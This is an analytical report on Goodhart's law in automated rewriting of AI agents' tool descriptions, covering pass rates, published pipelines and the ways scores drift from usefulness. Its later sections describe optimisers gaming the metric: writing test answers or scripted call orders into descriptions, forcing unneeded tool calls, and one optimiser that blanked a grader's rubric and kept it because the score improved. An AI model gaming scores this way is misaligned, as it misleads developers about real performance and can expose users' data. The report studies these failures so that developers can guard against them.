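# Goodhart's law when AI models optimise tool definitions for task success

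## Tool definitions, pass rates and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people make it a target. It comes from monetary policy, and later writers have applied it to school examinations, citation counts and machine learning. One recent application concerns AI *agents*, which are language models that work on a task in a loop, calling software tools and reading the results. An agent chooses its tools by reading short descriptions of them. Developers now let models rewrite these descriptions many times, keeping the versions with which an agent completes more test tasks. The share of completed tasks then becomes the target, and it may stop reflecting what the developers wanted from the tool.

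### One request, step by step

The text that a model sees about a tool is its *tool definition*. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, contains a small one for a weather service:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | `get_weather` |
| Description | Get the current weather in a given location |
| Parameter `location` | text, required; a city and state |
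| Parameter `unit` | optional; either `celsius` or `fahrenheit` |

The last two rows make up the *schema*, the machine-readable list of a tool's parameters, their types and allowed values.

Suppose a user asks about the weather in Paris, the example question in OpenAI's *Function calling*. The application sends the question and the tool definition to the model's provider, which puts both in the model's context, the text the model processes before it writes anything. Anthropic builds a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any instructions from the developer. OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message in a syntax it has trained its models on, and bills the developer for them as input.

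The model then produces either an ordinary answer or a tool call. By default the model chooses between them, and the weather program's code plays no part in the choice. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives the example of a user who asks whether to bring an umbrella. The agent might call the weather tool, answer from general knowledge, or ask where the user is. If the model calls the tool for Paris, it writes the tool's name and the arguments, taking "Paris" from the user. The user never mentioned a unit, so if the model fills in `celsius`, it takes that value from the schema.

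The application, not the model, now runs the weather code. It sends the result (25 degrees in OpenAI's example) back to the model as more text, and the model either writes its reply or makes another call. An agent repeats this cycle until the model stops requesting tools.

The model never sees the program behind the tool. It receives only the schema and the returned result, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. If the weather service covered only American cities, the model could not learn this before its first failed call unless someone had written it into the definition.

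### Documentation that is also prompt

Many tools reach agents through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard by which servers offer tools to agents. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of the texts that MCP servers supply, calls it a de facto standard. The agent's software asks a server for its list of tools, receives their definitions, and later sends the server any call that the model makes. An agent may connect to many servers, so its list of tools can combine definitions written by people who have never heard of each other. The *candidate pool* is the set of tools from which an agent chooses for a given request.

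Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), in the July 2026 revision of the standard, defines the description field as a "human-readable description of functionality", which treats it as documentation. The same page calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the context. OpenAI and Anthropic define the field more broadly. OpenAI asks for details of when and how to use the function, while Anthropic asks for what the tool does, when an agent should use it and how it behaves. The description is therefore both documentation, which can be checked for truth and completeness, and part of the prompt, which changes the probabilities of what the model writes next. The truth of the description is only one of the factors that determine that change.

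A developer can change an agent's behaviour by editing a tool's description, without touching its code. When Anthropic launched a web search tool for Claude, its engineers noticed that the model kept appending "2025" to search queries, which biased the results. They fixed this by improving the tool's description. Anthropic also credits precise refinements to tool descriptions for Claude Sonnet 3.5's then-leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but does not say how much they contributed.

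Anthropic's advice to programmers rests on the same dependence. Its guide compares a poor and a good description of the same stock-price tool. The poor one has seven words. The good one adds which exchanges the tool covers, that the price is in US dollars, when to use the tool, and that it returns nothing else about the company. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in tool performance. OpenAI recommends an "intern test", in which the programmer checks whether a person could use the function correctly given only the text that the model gets. This assumes that text which works well for a human reader will also work well for the model, which is reasonable for text that people write for other people but less safe for text that a program has selected for its effect on a model.

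Few rules govern the text of tool definitions. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends a length and a character set for names and requires a valid schema. *Writing Effective MCP Tools*, from the unofficial tutorial modelcontextprotocol.info, points out that the specification offers no guidance on writing definitions that lead a model to pick tools correctly. *From Docs to Descriptions* attributes a "reliability gap" to this looseness, in which descriptions often misrepresent what a tool does or omit something essential. The looseness also leaves a lot of room to tune the text.

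*Skills* depend on wording in much the same way. A skill is a packaged set of instructions that an agent loads when the skill's short description seems to match the request. If it doesn't, the agent never reads the instructions, however good they are.

### How developers score a definition

Developers compare wordings by running the agent on a *task suite*, a set of test tasks. Anthropic recommends realistic tasks with several steps, such as scheduling a meeting with a colleague for the following week, attaching the notes from the last planning meeting and reserving a conference room. A *grader* then checks whether the agent has completed the task. The grader can be a simple string comparison or another language model that judges the response. Graders also make mistakes, and Anthropic warns against ones so strict that they reject a correct answer over its punctuation.

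The *pass rate* is the share of tasks in the suite that the agent completes according to the grader. For a definition *d* and a suite of *n* tasks,

P(*d*) = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*,

where *g*ᵢ is 1 if the grader accepts the agent's work on task *i* and 0 if it does not. The formula mentions only the definition, but the number depends just as much on the model, the other tools in the candidate pool, the choice of tasks and the grader. It also varies from run to run, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

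P(*d*) leaves out many other features of a run. An agent scores 1 whether it finds the answer in one call or fifteen. Anthropic therefore suggests also recording the number of calls, the running time, the tokens (the units of text for which providers charge) and the tool errors. These figures affect which wording is chosen only if a developer includes them in the grader or in the rule for choosing a definition.

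The *optimiser* is the model or program that proposes new definitions and keeps those that score better. In the simple version that Anthropic describes, a developer pastes the transcripts of the test runs into Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and lets it revise the tools. More elaborate methods automate the whole cycle. In either case the developer needs to divide the tasks by use:

- *Training tasks* are those whose results the optimiser sees when it rewrites a definition.
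- *Validation tasks* serve to choose among the candidate definitions.
- *Held-out tasks* play no part in rewriting or choosing; the developer keeps them for a final measurement.

If an optimiser produces fifty candidates and the developer picks the one with the best validation score, that score reflects luck as well as merit and will tend to be too high. An unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance requires held-out tasks that were not used to choose it. Anthropic used held-out test sets for its internal tools to avoid overfitting to what it called its "training" evaluations.

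### From monetary targets to pass rates

Charles Goodhart, the British economist the law is named after, was concerned with inflation. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted an intermediate quantity they could manage in order to control prices, and many chose the money supply. There are several ways to measure money, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation. Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971. Goodhart (1984) described running it as troublesome and at times unhappy in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper.

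By 1975 many of the statistical relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the turbulence of 1973–74 would explain some of this, but *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of a first-person account of the episode, reports that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures of money that the banks had chosen as targets. The governor of the Bank of Canada reputedly remarked, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

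At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart stated the pattern as a law: any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He meant it as a humorous aside, and by the same account he based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on research practice by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, places her sentence in a discussion of examination performance.

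Strathern uses "target" for the measure itself, once people aim at it. Writers on machine learning often use the word for the goal that the measure stands in for, and the rest of this discussion does the same. The *proxy* is the quantity that developers measure and optimise, here the pass rate. The *target* is usefulness in real work, which means that the agent handles requests correctly, at an acceptable cost and without effects that the user would object to.

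Goodhart's wording fits tool definitions rather well. The observed regularity is that, among definitions engineers ordinarily write, a higher pass rate probably goes with greater usefulness, because a clear account of the tool helps both on the test suite and outside it. The optimiser applies pressure by trying many wordings, including some no engineer would think of, and keeping those that raise the score. The relation between score and usefulness may not hold for wordings that engineers would not have written.

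The first-person account ties Goodhart's law to the Lucas critique, which argues that a change of policy changes the behaviour of the people under it, who now have an incentive to meet the target. But rewriting tool definitions can make a pass rate unreliable even if no one has such an incentive or games the test, because selecting definitions by score is enough. Since the law began as an aside about a handful of monetary aggregates, developers can't use it to determine how much optimisation is too much, or whether a particular pass rate has become unreliable, and need experiments to find out.

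### A calendar tool

The following example and its figures are invented. A company gives its office assistant a tool called `find_events`, with two parameters (a start date and an end date) and the description "Returns the events in the user's calendar between two dates." The developers write a suite of 40 tasks that need the calendar, such as finding a free hour, moving an appointment or checking for a clash. The assistant passes 26. In most of the failures, it guesses that the user is free without opening the calendar.

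An optimiser reads the failures and rewrites the description. An early version adds that the tool suits questions about meetings and appointments, and the pass rate rises. Later versions go further, and the winning one begins, "Always check the calendar before answering any request that mentions a day, a time or a person." With this description and the same tool code, the agent passes 38 of 40 tasks.

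Then the company releases the assistant. A user asks for a French translation of "See you on Friday", and the agent looks up Friday's appointments first. Another wants a thank-you note to Maria for last week's dinner, and the agent searches last week. Translation is one of Anthropic's own examples of work that needs no tool. Suppose that of every 1,000 real requests 100 need the calendar, and that the agent serves such a request well whenever it makes the call:

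| | First description | Final description |
|---|---|---|
| Suite tasks passed, of 40 | 26 (65%) | 38 (95%) |
| Calls on the 100 requests that need the calendar | 65 | 95 |
| Calls on the 900 requests that do not | 9 | 270 |

The suite measures only the second row, where the new description gets 30 more users a proper answer. But the agent also makes 261 more calls that nobody needed, and nearly three quarters of its calendar calls are now unnecessary. Each one uses time and tokens, and puts a user's private appointments into the context of a request that had nothing to do with them. If a well-served request does *b* of good and a needless call does *c* of harm, the change in usefulness is 30*b* − 261*c*. The new description does harm on balance once *c* exceeds about 11.5% of *b*. The pass rate gives no information about *c*, and neither would held-out tasks drawn from the same stock of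 calendar problems.

A tutorial at modelcontextprotocol.info shows how hard it can be to judge a rewrite from its score. It defines eight tools for a support-ticket system and uses a small program to check whether each of eight test requests matches the right tool. The program counts shared words and involves no language model, so it tests only the vocabulary of the definitions. After some requests failed, five descriptions were reworded by hand. One test request was to remove a duplicate ticket. In the first draft, the deletion tool's description used the verb "delete", while the description of the tool for creating tickets contained the word "duplicates". The revision uses "remove" for the deletion tool and drops "duplicates" from the other description. It also changes "Return one support ticket" to "Show one support ticket", and one of the test requests begins with "Show me".

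The tutorial advises developers to use their users' words. If the eight requests are typical of what users type, the author followed that advice and the tools got better. If not, the descriptions now fit eight sentences that the author happened to write. Testing the revised definitions on requests that the author had not seen while rewording them would help to show which is the case.

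## How models rewrite tool definitions, and what they gain

Automated methods have a language model do the rewording that the tutorial's author did by hand. The model can read many more failures and try many more wordings than a person would. Most of these methods repeat the same cycle. The developer runs the agent on the training tasks and saves the transcripts, including the arguments of every call and any error messages. A model reads the failed runs, works out what in the definition misled the agent, and writes a new version. The agent then attempts the tasks again, and the developer keeps the new version if the score rises. The methods differ mainly in what the rewriting model reads and which score determines whether a new version is kept.

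### Anthropic's loop

In Anthropic's version, described in September 2025, Claude Code explores the tools and drafts dozens of test prompts, each with a correct answer or outcome. A short program then starts a separate agent for each prompt. Anthropic recommends telling these agents to write down their reasoning and feedback on the tools before each call. Claude Code can then use the transcripts to revise many tools at once and keep each description consistent with the code behind it.

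To diagnose problems with a tool, Anthropic advises developers to read the raw transcripts as well as the agent's feedback, because what the agent leaves out can matter more than what it includes. Frequent invalid-parameter errors suggest that a tool's description is unclear or needs an example. But counting errors would not have revealed Claude's habit of adding "2025" to web searches, because a query with a year in it is valid. That habit shows only in the arguments and results of the calls.

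Anthropic ran the loop on its internal tools for Slack (workplace messaging) and Asana (project management), using tasks built from the company's own projects, documents and messages. On held-out tasks, the optimised tools did better than "expert" versions written by its researchers or generated by Claude. The account doesn't give the number of held-out tasks, or how often the engineers consulted the held-out scores while making changes. Held-out tasks become validation tasks once their scores influence decisions, so readers can't tell how independent the final measurement was. Claude Code also changed both the tools' code and their descriptions, and the published comparison doesn't separate their effects.

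### Microsoft's pipeline for skill descriptions

Microsoft has published a version in which a program runs every step. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, applied it to an office group-chat agent with nine skills, among them calendar scheduling, email and web search. A language model acting as planner compares each request with the skills' descriptions and picks one or more skills. If two descriptions overlap, requests go to the wrong skill. The pipeline rewrites one skill's description at a time and judges it by where the requests end up, whether or not the skill then does its job well. It works as follows:

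1. A model receives the skill's name and writes an initial description of what the skill does.
2. The planner routes a set of training queries for which the developers know the correct skills. The program collects the *true positives* (queries that rightly reached the skill), the *false positives* (queries that reached it but belonged elsewhere) and the *false negatives* (queries that belonged to it but went elsewhere), and computes a score called F1.
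3. If this is the highest F1 so far, the program stores the description as the current best.
4. If F1 has reached 90%, the loop stops.
5. Otherwise a model receives the current description with up to five false positives, up to five false negatives and a matching number of true positives. It looks for a pattern in the errors and revises the description, which goes back to step 2. The loop runs for ten rounds at most.
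6. The program returns the description with the highest training F1.

F1 combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the queries reaching the skill that belong there, and *recall* is the share of the queries belonging to the skill that reach it. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Suppose that 40 of 400 queries belong to the calendar skill, and that the planner sends it 45 queries, 36 of them rightly. Precision is 36/45 = 80%, recall is 36/40 = 90%, and F1 is 72/85, or about 85%. A description that drew all 400 queries to the calendar would have perfect recall but a precision of 10%, and F1 would fall to 18%. F1 therefore penalises the kind of grabbing that the pass rate of the invented calendar tool missed, as long as the test queries include enough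 that belong elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues tested the automatic descriptions on 372 synthetic cases that product and engineering experts had written. They replaced one skill's description at a time and left the other eight hand-tuned. F1 averaged 79.2% with an automatic description in place and 79.4% with all nine hand-tuned. Depending on the skill, the change ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.6. Repeated runs of the pipeline varied by about 0.8 points per skill, so the average difference is well within the variation between runs. An applied scientist needed 120 minutes to tune a description by hand and the pipeline took 3.8 minutes, but this comparison covers only one skill. Zhou and colleagues did not report a test of all nine automatic descriptions together.

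Error feedback contributed less to the match with hand-tuned text than you would expect from the pipeline's design. Seven of the nine initial descriptions already scored 90% or more on the training queries, so the loop stopped before rewriting them. For those seven skills, the comparison is between hand-tuned text and a description that a model wrote from the skill's name. The loop did rewrite the other two descriptions, and their F1 on the test cases rose from 77.1% to 81.0% and from 78.3% to 79.7%, much less than it rose on the training queries.

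### One rewrite or several

Zhou and colleagues also tried a shorter procedure, in which the model receives the initial description and all the misrouted training queries, then revises the description once. On the office agent, this gave the same average, 79.2%.

The paper repeats the comparison on ToolBench, a public collection of about 16,000 web services. Here a search program first picks 20 candidate tools for each query, and the descriptions affect both this search and the final choice. A single rewrite raised F1 by 4.45 points over the original descriptions, compared with 4.65 points for up to ten rounds and 5.07 for up to thirty. Feeding back only one type of error, rewriting the rival tool's description at the same time, or using 5 training examples of each kind instead of 20 changed the gain by at most half a point. The paper therefore advises rewriting once and stopping.

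In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a different result with a more elaborate loop that scores whole tasks. For each tool, a model compares every failed run with the correct solution and identifies the parts of the documentation that may have caused the failure. It then plans changes that each add, remove or refine one kind of information, such as a usage example or a condition for calling the tool, and writes a new version from this plan. The model always works from the original documentation so that repeated rewrites don't drift from what the tool does. A version remains a candidate only if the agent does at least as well on the validation tasks with it as with the original. After five rounds, the program picks the best candidate, or the shortest if several tie. Notes on earlier failures and useful edits carry over to later rounds and to other tools in the same domain.

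The tests covered 74 tools, with 829 queries held out for the final measurement. Averaged over the settings that Lu and colleagues tried, the agent's success rate with rewritten documentation was nearly double the rate with the original, a relative increase of 96%. In the data-analysis domain, the success rate was 80% higher in relative terms after five rounds than after one. The choice of rewriting model made an even larger difference. The agent completed 21% of the test queries with documentation rewritten by GPT-4o and 56% with documentation rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5.

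The two findings on repetition are probably compatible, because the studies scored different things. To route a query, the planner must distinguish one skill from another, and a list of misrouted queries shows the whole boundary between them at once. A complete task can fail over the choice of tool, then over a date format, then over the meaning of the result. The agent reaches each later obstacle only after a rewrite has removed the earlier one, so running it again reveals new faults. The advice to stop after one rewrite is therefore well supported for text that routes requests, but not for definitions that developers score by task success.

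### Methods with other sources of feedback

Both pipelines need queries with known answers. DRAFT and Play2Prompt avoid this requirement by letting a model try the tool out. According to *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), a model in DRAFT makes trial calls, looks for discrepancies between the documentation and what happened, and rewrites the documentation, which then informs the next round of calls.

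Play2Prompt runs two searches in a row. According to *PLAY2PROMPT* (2025), the first generates examples of the tool in use, calling the tool as it goes. The second generates versions of the documentation and uses the examples as validation tasks to choose among them. Both use beam search, which keeps only a few of the best candidates after each round and develops those further. The agent then receives the winning documentation and some of the examples. Trial calls can uncover undocumented facts, such as a date format that the server rejects. Lu and colleagues object that feedback like DRAFT's comes from isolated calls, so it misses the failures that arise when an agent works through a whole task.

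*EASYTOOL* (2024) condenses tool documentation using only the original text. It uses one prompt to have a model reduce the text to the tool's purpose, and another to have it add the parameters and examples of their use. In tests by Lu and colleagues, this cut the average length of a tool's documentation from 153 tokens to 83, whereas DRAFT and their own method both lengthened it to about 189.

Zitnik Lab's *Optimizer Tools* documents an optimiser for ToolUniverse, the laboratory's collection of tools for AI agents. A model generates test calls with varied arguments from the tool's schema, the program runs them, and a model rewrites the descriptions of the tool and its parameters based on the results. The cycle ends when a quality score from 1 to 10 reaches a threshold, or after a set number of rounds. The proxy is a model's rating of the text, since no agent attempts a user's task.

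GEPA is a general method for optimising prompts. A model reflects in words on what went wrong in earlier runs and proposes changes to the prompt, and the better versions become the basis for further ones. Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) applied GEPA to tool definitions in *AT-AT*, a Netflix study, by treating a whole set of tools as one prompt. They limited it to one round of reflection to make it comparable with the other methods they tested, so their results give little indication of what GEPA can do with more rounds.

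### A model trained to rewrite

All these methods start over with each new tool or set of tools. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model at the software company Intuit to rewrite the descriptions of tools it had never seen. They called it Trace-Free+ because it needs no traces (records of an agent's runs) after training. They reasoned that a description can help an agent in only a limited number of ways, and that these recur from tool to tool.

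One example is a tool described as "Fetches the year a particular scientific work was published." When a user asks about Newton's law of universal gravitation, the agent enters "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title, and the call fails. If the description asks for the full title of the work, the agent enters *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and gets the year.

To build the training data, Guo and colleagues took 991 working web tools and had a model write 2,189 queries that each need several calls. To improve the tools' descriptions, they first had a model rewrite each one using general documentation guidelines, without seeing any failures. They then ran an agent on the queries, extracted general rules from its failures and had a model add the relevant rules to each description. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to write these final descriptions.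 Some training examples included a summary of the agent's runs, while others contained only the original description and the schema. The share without a summary rose from 10% in the first stage of training to 90% in the second, so the model first learned how failures bear on a good description and then had to write one without seeing them.

The main test ran GPT-4.1 as the agent on StableToolBench, a suite derived from ToolBench, with descriptions of 4,585 tools that were absent from the training data. At every step the test program called the correct tool, even if the agent had chosen another, so that one mistake would not affect later steps. A query counted as a success only if the agent got every step right.

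| Descriptions | Multi-step queries | Single-step queries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| Rewritten by guidelines alone | 41.5% | 61.6% |
| Rewritten by Trace-Free+ | 44.6% | 60.7% |

Trace-Free+ gained 11.1 points over the original descriptions on multi-step queries, but it fell slightly behind simple prompting with guidelines on single-step queries. Guo and colleagues attribute this to their training queries, which needed three tools on average. EasyTool's condensed descriptions scored below the originals with this newer agent. In another multi-step test, where the agent's own choice of tool took effect, the researchers added up to 150 other tools to the candidate pool. Trace-Free+ had its largest advantage over the originals in this test, averaging 61% in relative terms.

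Guo and colleagues sorted the useful content of descriptions into five kinds and counted how many descriptions contained each, using tools from the media and finance categories:

| Kind of information | Example | Original | Guidelines | Trace-Free+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to use the tool, and when not | For lists of artworks, not for their dimensions | 3.3% | 99.7% | 97.2% |
| Values that must come from another tool | Take the player's ID from the player list | 0.3% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
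| What the tool returns | Logo and website, but no videos | 11.6% | 98.6% | 27.0% |
| Limits on a parameter's values | A whole number from 1 to 100 | 9.9% | 87.9% | 94.2% |
| Parameters that depend on each other | Longitude requires latitude | 0.3% | 8.5% | 17.1% |

These percentages count descriptions that contain a statement of each kind, whether or not the statement is true. One service rates how walkable an address is. Its original description was "Get Walk Score", and the entry for one parameter had been copied from a movie database. Trace-Free+ added the valid ranges of latitude and longitude, which anyone could confirm. It also added that two optional parameters accept only the value "1", which it could not check because it never calls the tool. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent limits that the server doesn't enforce, but they have not measured how often. An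 invented limit might never lower the score on the test suite, yet still keep an agent from making a call that would have worked.

### How much of the gain is missing information

The guideline rewrites offer the best available estimate of how much of the gain came from spelling out what the original descriptions had left implicit. A language model wrote them using only the schema and its general knowledge, without seeing any failures, and they still account for 8.0 of the 11.1 points gained on multi-step queries, or about seven tenths. This share is not entirely free of selection by score, because Guo and colleagues had refined the guidelines by checking how well an agent performed with the resulting descriptions.

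Lu and colleagues examined the documentation of 24,955 tools from 14 public datasets. Every dataset included names and basic descriptions, but only two stated the conditions under which an agent may call a tool. They then added such conditions by hand, without an optimiser, to the tools of an office-work benchmark. Success rates rose by between 0.75 and 11.25 points in all three domains for which the paper gives results. Another addition, marking which parameters are required, raised the success rate by 2.5 points in data analysis but lowered it by 5.6 points in email management.

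Rewriting achieves little where the text is already good, as we would expect if missing information explains most of the gain. The original descriptions in ToolBench are short notes for programmers, such as "Search Book by its name", and Zhou and colleagues caution that this inflates the gains measured there. Within ToolBench, tools whose original description scored below 65% on the training queries gained 6.3 points on other queries, while the rest gained 0.6. The automatic descriptions did not improve Microsoft's own agent, where people had already tuned the text.

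The Netflix study points the same way. Its optimiser is a coding agent that reads transcripts and edits tool descriptions and, where the developer permits it, the tools' code. Ravichandran and colleagues tried it on simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench-verified, a manually corrected benchmark, with 30 trials for each held-out task:

| Domain | Original tools | Descriptions edited | Descriptions and code edited |
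|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 51.3% | 59.2% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Telecom | 29.5% | 31.2% | 36.8% |

Editing descriptions alone produced no statistically significant changes, and editing both descriptions and code produced a significant gain only in the telecom domain. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the description-only version started without transcripts in its prompt, although it could open them as files. In one airline conversation, editing the code gave the agent information that rewording the description could not. A customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a refund. The original tool returned the booking date, and the agent accepted the claim and cancelled the reservation. The edited tool also returned the hours since booking, about 321, and the agent refused.

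In the study's retail domain, GEPA returned the tool file unchanged, yet the "optimised" tools scored 0.9 points below the originals. This suggests that differences of about this size in the study's results are not meaningful.

On three of Netflix's internal MCP servers, editing only the tool descriptions reduced the agent's tool calls on held-out tasks by 24% to 33%. The agent passed eight of eleven tasks instead of six on one server, with no change on the other two. These numbers are too small to establish a higher pass rate, and a separate score for answer quality fell on two of the three servers.

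Most of the measured gain over thin descriptions therefore probably comes from plain information that the original text lacked. It is less clear whether the 3.1 points by which Trace-Free+ beat the guideline rewrites, and the improvement that Lu and colleagues saw in later rounds, came from further facts about the tools or from wording that happens to suit the agent and the tasks. None of these studies compares an optimised description with a plainly worded one that contains the same facts. That comparison would matter most for long runs of the loop, because once a definition contains everything an agent needs to know about a tool, any further gain must come from something other than added information.

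## Four ways a pass rate can stop tracking usefulness

A gain that doesn't come from added information may still help users, or it may improve only the score. A developer who sees only the pass rate can't tell which. Dividing the gap between pass rate and usefulness into parts makes this easier to work out, because each part has its own cause and remedy.

### Three gaps between score and usefulness

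Let P be a definition's score on the test suite. Three further quantities fit on the same scale from 0 to 1:

- Q is the score the definition would average on an unlimited supply of tasks from the same source as the suite, with the same grader, model and tools.
- R is the average the same grader would give on real requests, with the model and tools that users actually have.
- U is usefulness: the average credit that requests would earn from a judge who knew everything relevant, including the cost of each call and any effect the user would mind.

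The difference between pass rate and usefulness is then

P − U = (P − Q) + (Q − R) + (R − U).

P − Q is the *sampling gap*, Q − R the *setting gap* and R − U the *grading gap*. Each can be positive or negative.

In the invented calendar assistant example, the grader checks only whether the answer is right, so it would also accept the agent's work on the 900 requests that don't need the calendar. A translation, for instance, is still correct if the agent checks Friday's appointments first. Suppose that each needless call does a fifth as much harm as a well-served request does good.

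| | First description | Final description | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite score, P | 65.0% | 95.0% | +30.0 |
| Fresh calendar tasks, Q | 65.0% | 95.0% | +30.0 |
| Real requests, same grader, R | 96.5% | 99.5% | +3.0 |
| Usefulness, U | 96.3% | 94.1% | −2.2 |

The final description's pass rate is within a point of its usefulness, but only because a setting gap of −4.5 points and a grading gap of 5.4 points nearly cancel. The first description's pass rate understates its usefulness by 31 points. A developer comparing the two sees the pass rate rise by 30 points, although usefulness has fallen by 2.2. The change in the gap between definitions therefore matters more than the size of the gap for any one definition.

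Adding test tasks shrinks the sampling gap, whose typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, but it doesn't shrink the other two gaps. A suite of 40,000 calendar problems would still contain no translation tasks, and its grader would still ignore needless tool calls.

Overfitting in the usual sense is a sampling gap that grows during optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls it a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly. It describes "prompt distributional overfitting", where an optimised prompt does worse on harder or related tasks, though it may still do well on held-out tasks from the original source. This report calls that a setting gap, and held-out tasks from the same source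 won't reveal it.

### The four variants

The three gaps show where a failure occurs, but not how optimisation produces it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) provides the usual classification of mechanisms. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and who accepts whatever scores above some threshold. Here the regulator is the developer, who accepts or rejects tool definitions.

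**Regressional Goodhart** can arise from noise alone. If the metric equals the goal plus a random error, a very high score probably reflects both a good definition and a lucky error. For example, a tool definition may score best of many candidates on a small suite, then lose part of its lead on fresh tasks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) has a likely case involving prompts rather than tool definitions. GEPA picked a winning rewrite for each of two prompts used by models that check clinical notes for omissions. On held-out notes, one rewrite caught 22 of 131 omissions, compared with 21 for the original prompt, and the other caught 11, compared with 17 for its original.

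**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection leads to a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal kinds to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal kind into two subtypes, both of which can arise from a description unlike any the developer has tested. In one, the developer's picture of the relation was too simple from the start. Suppose that engineers write descriptions of 50 to 150 words, and the longer ones work better. Each extra word also takes up a little of the model's context on every request. The effect is too small to notice at 150 words but perhaps not at 1,500, especially if users have a hundred other tools installed. In the other subtype, the relation itself changes. Among ordinary descriptions, those that produce more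 calls may do so by helping the agent recognise suitable requests, whereas "Always call this tool first" produces more calls whether or not the tool suits the request.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose a grader gives credit when the agent's calls match a list written by the task's author. With ordinary definitions, matching the list is correlated with success, because an agent that understands the tools tends to make the expected calls and finish the job. An optimiser can increase the match directly by writing "call `search_contacts`, then `find_events`, then `create_event`" into a description. The agent then makes the calls in the right order, whether or not it uses the results sensibly. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher changing pupils' grades. It requires neither noise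 nor extreme values, and a developer could break the correlation this way even if they understood it perfectly.

**Adversarial Goodhart** involves another party with its own goals. MCP server owners who are paid per call have a reason to write descriptions that get their tools called, whether or not those tools are the best available. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", in which a regulator creates the problem by rewarding the metric. It is named after a supposed episode in colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A developer does something similar by telling a model to raise the pass rate with any wording it can find. If the model can see the training tasks and their answers, it can write the answers into the tool's description, and the grader will accept them.

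An optimiser blurs the boundary between the causal and adversarial variants, because its search can find an exploit by accident. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that replaced a grading prompt's entire rubric with a placeholder. The grading model then returned unusable text, so the software filled in a default score of 3 out of 5. Because 3 happened to be near the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser kept the placeholder as an improvement.

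### Luck in choosing the best of twenty

The regressional variant is the only one whose size a developer can calculate in advance. Suppose an optimiser writes 20 descriptions that are all equally good, with a true pass rate of 70%, and the developer scores each on 50 tasks. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its random error, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. The winner will therefore show about 70 + 1.87 × 6.5 ≈ 82%, although it is no better than the other 19. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 2.3 points and the winner shows about 74%.

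| Candidates, all truly at 70% | Best score on 50 tasks | Best score on 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 71% |
| 20 | 82% | 74% |
| 100 | 86% | 76% |

Each extra candidate matters less as the number grows, because the largest of *k* normal errors increases only with about the square root of log *k*. Most of the error comes from the first couple of dozen candidates.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the general result the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. If each option's estimate is right on average, and a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate, then the chosen option's estimate will on average be at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if there is any chance of picking the wrong option. This is because the chosen option's estimate is never below the estimate for the truly best option. On average, the best option's estimate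 equals its true value, which no other option's true value can exceed. The argument doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent, or the options to be equally good.

Real candidates do differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. For normal errors, Gao and colleagues give the expected true value as

average + (score − average) × *V*ₜ / (*V*ₜ + *V*ₙ),

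where *V*ₜ is the variance of the candidates' true values and *V*ₙ the variance of the noise. Let the true pass rates of the 20 descriptions vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points. On 50 tasks, less than a fifth of the winner's lead over the average is then real: it shows about 83% and truly passes about 72%. On 400 tasks it shows about 77% and truly passes about 74%. A larger suite gives a more honest score and also picks a better description.

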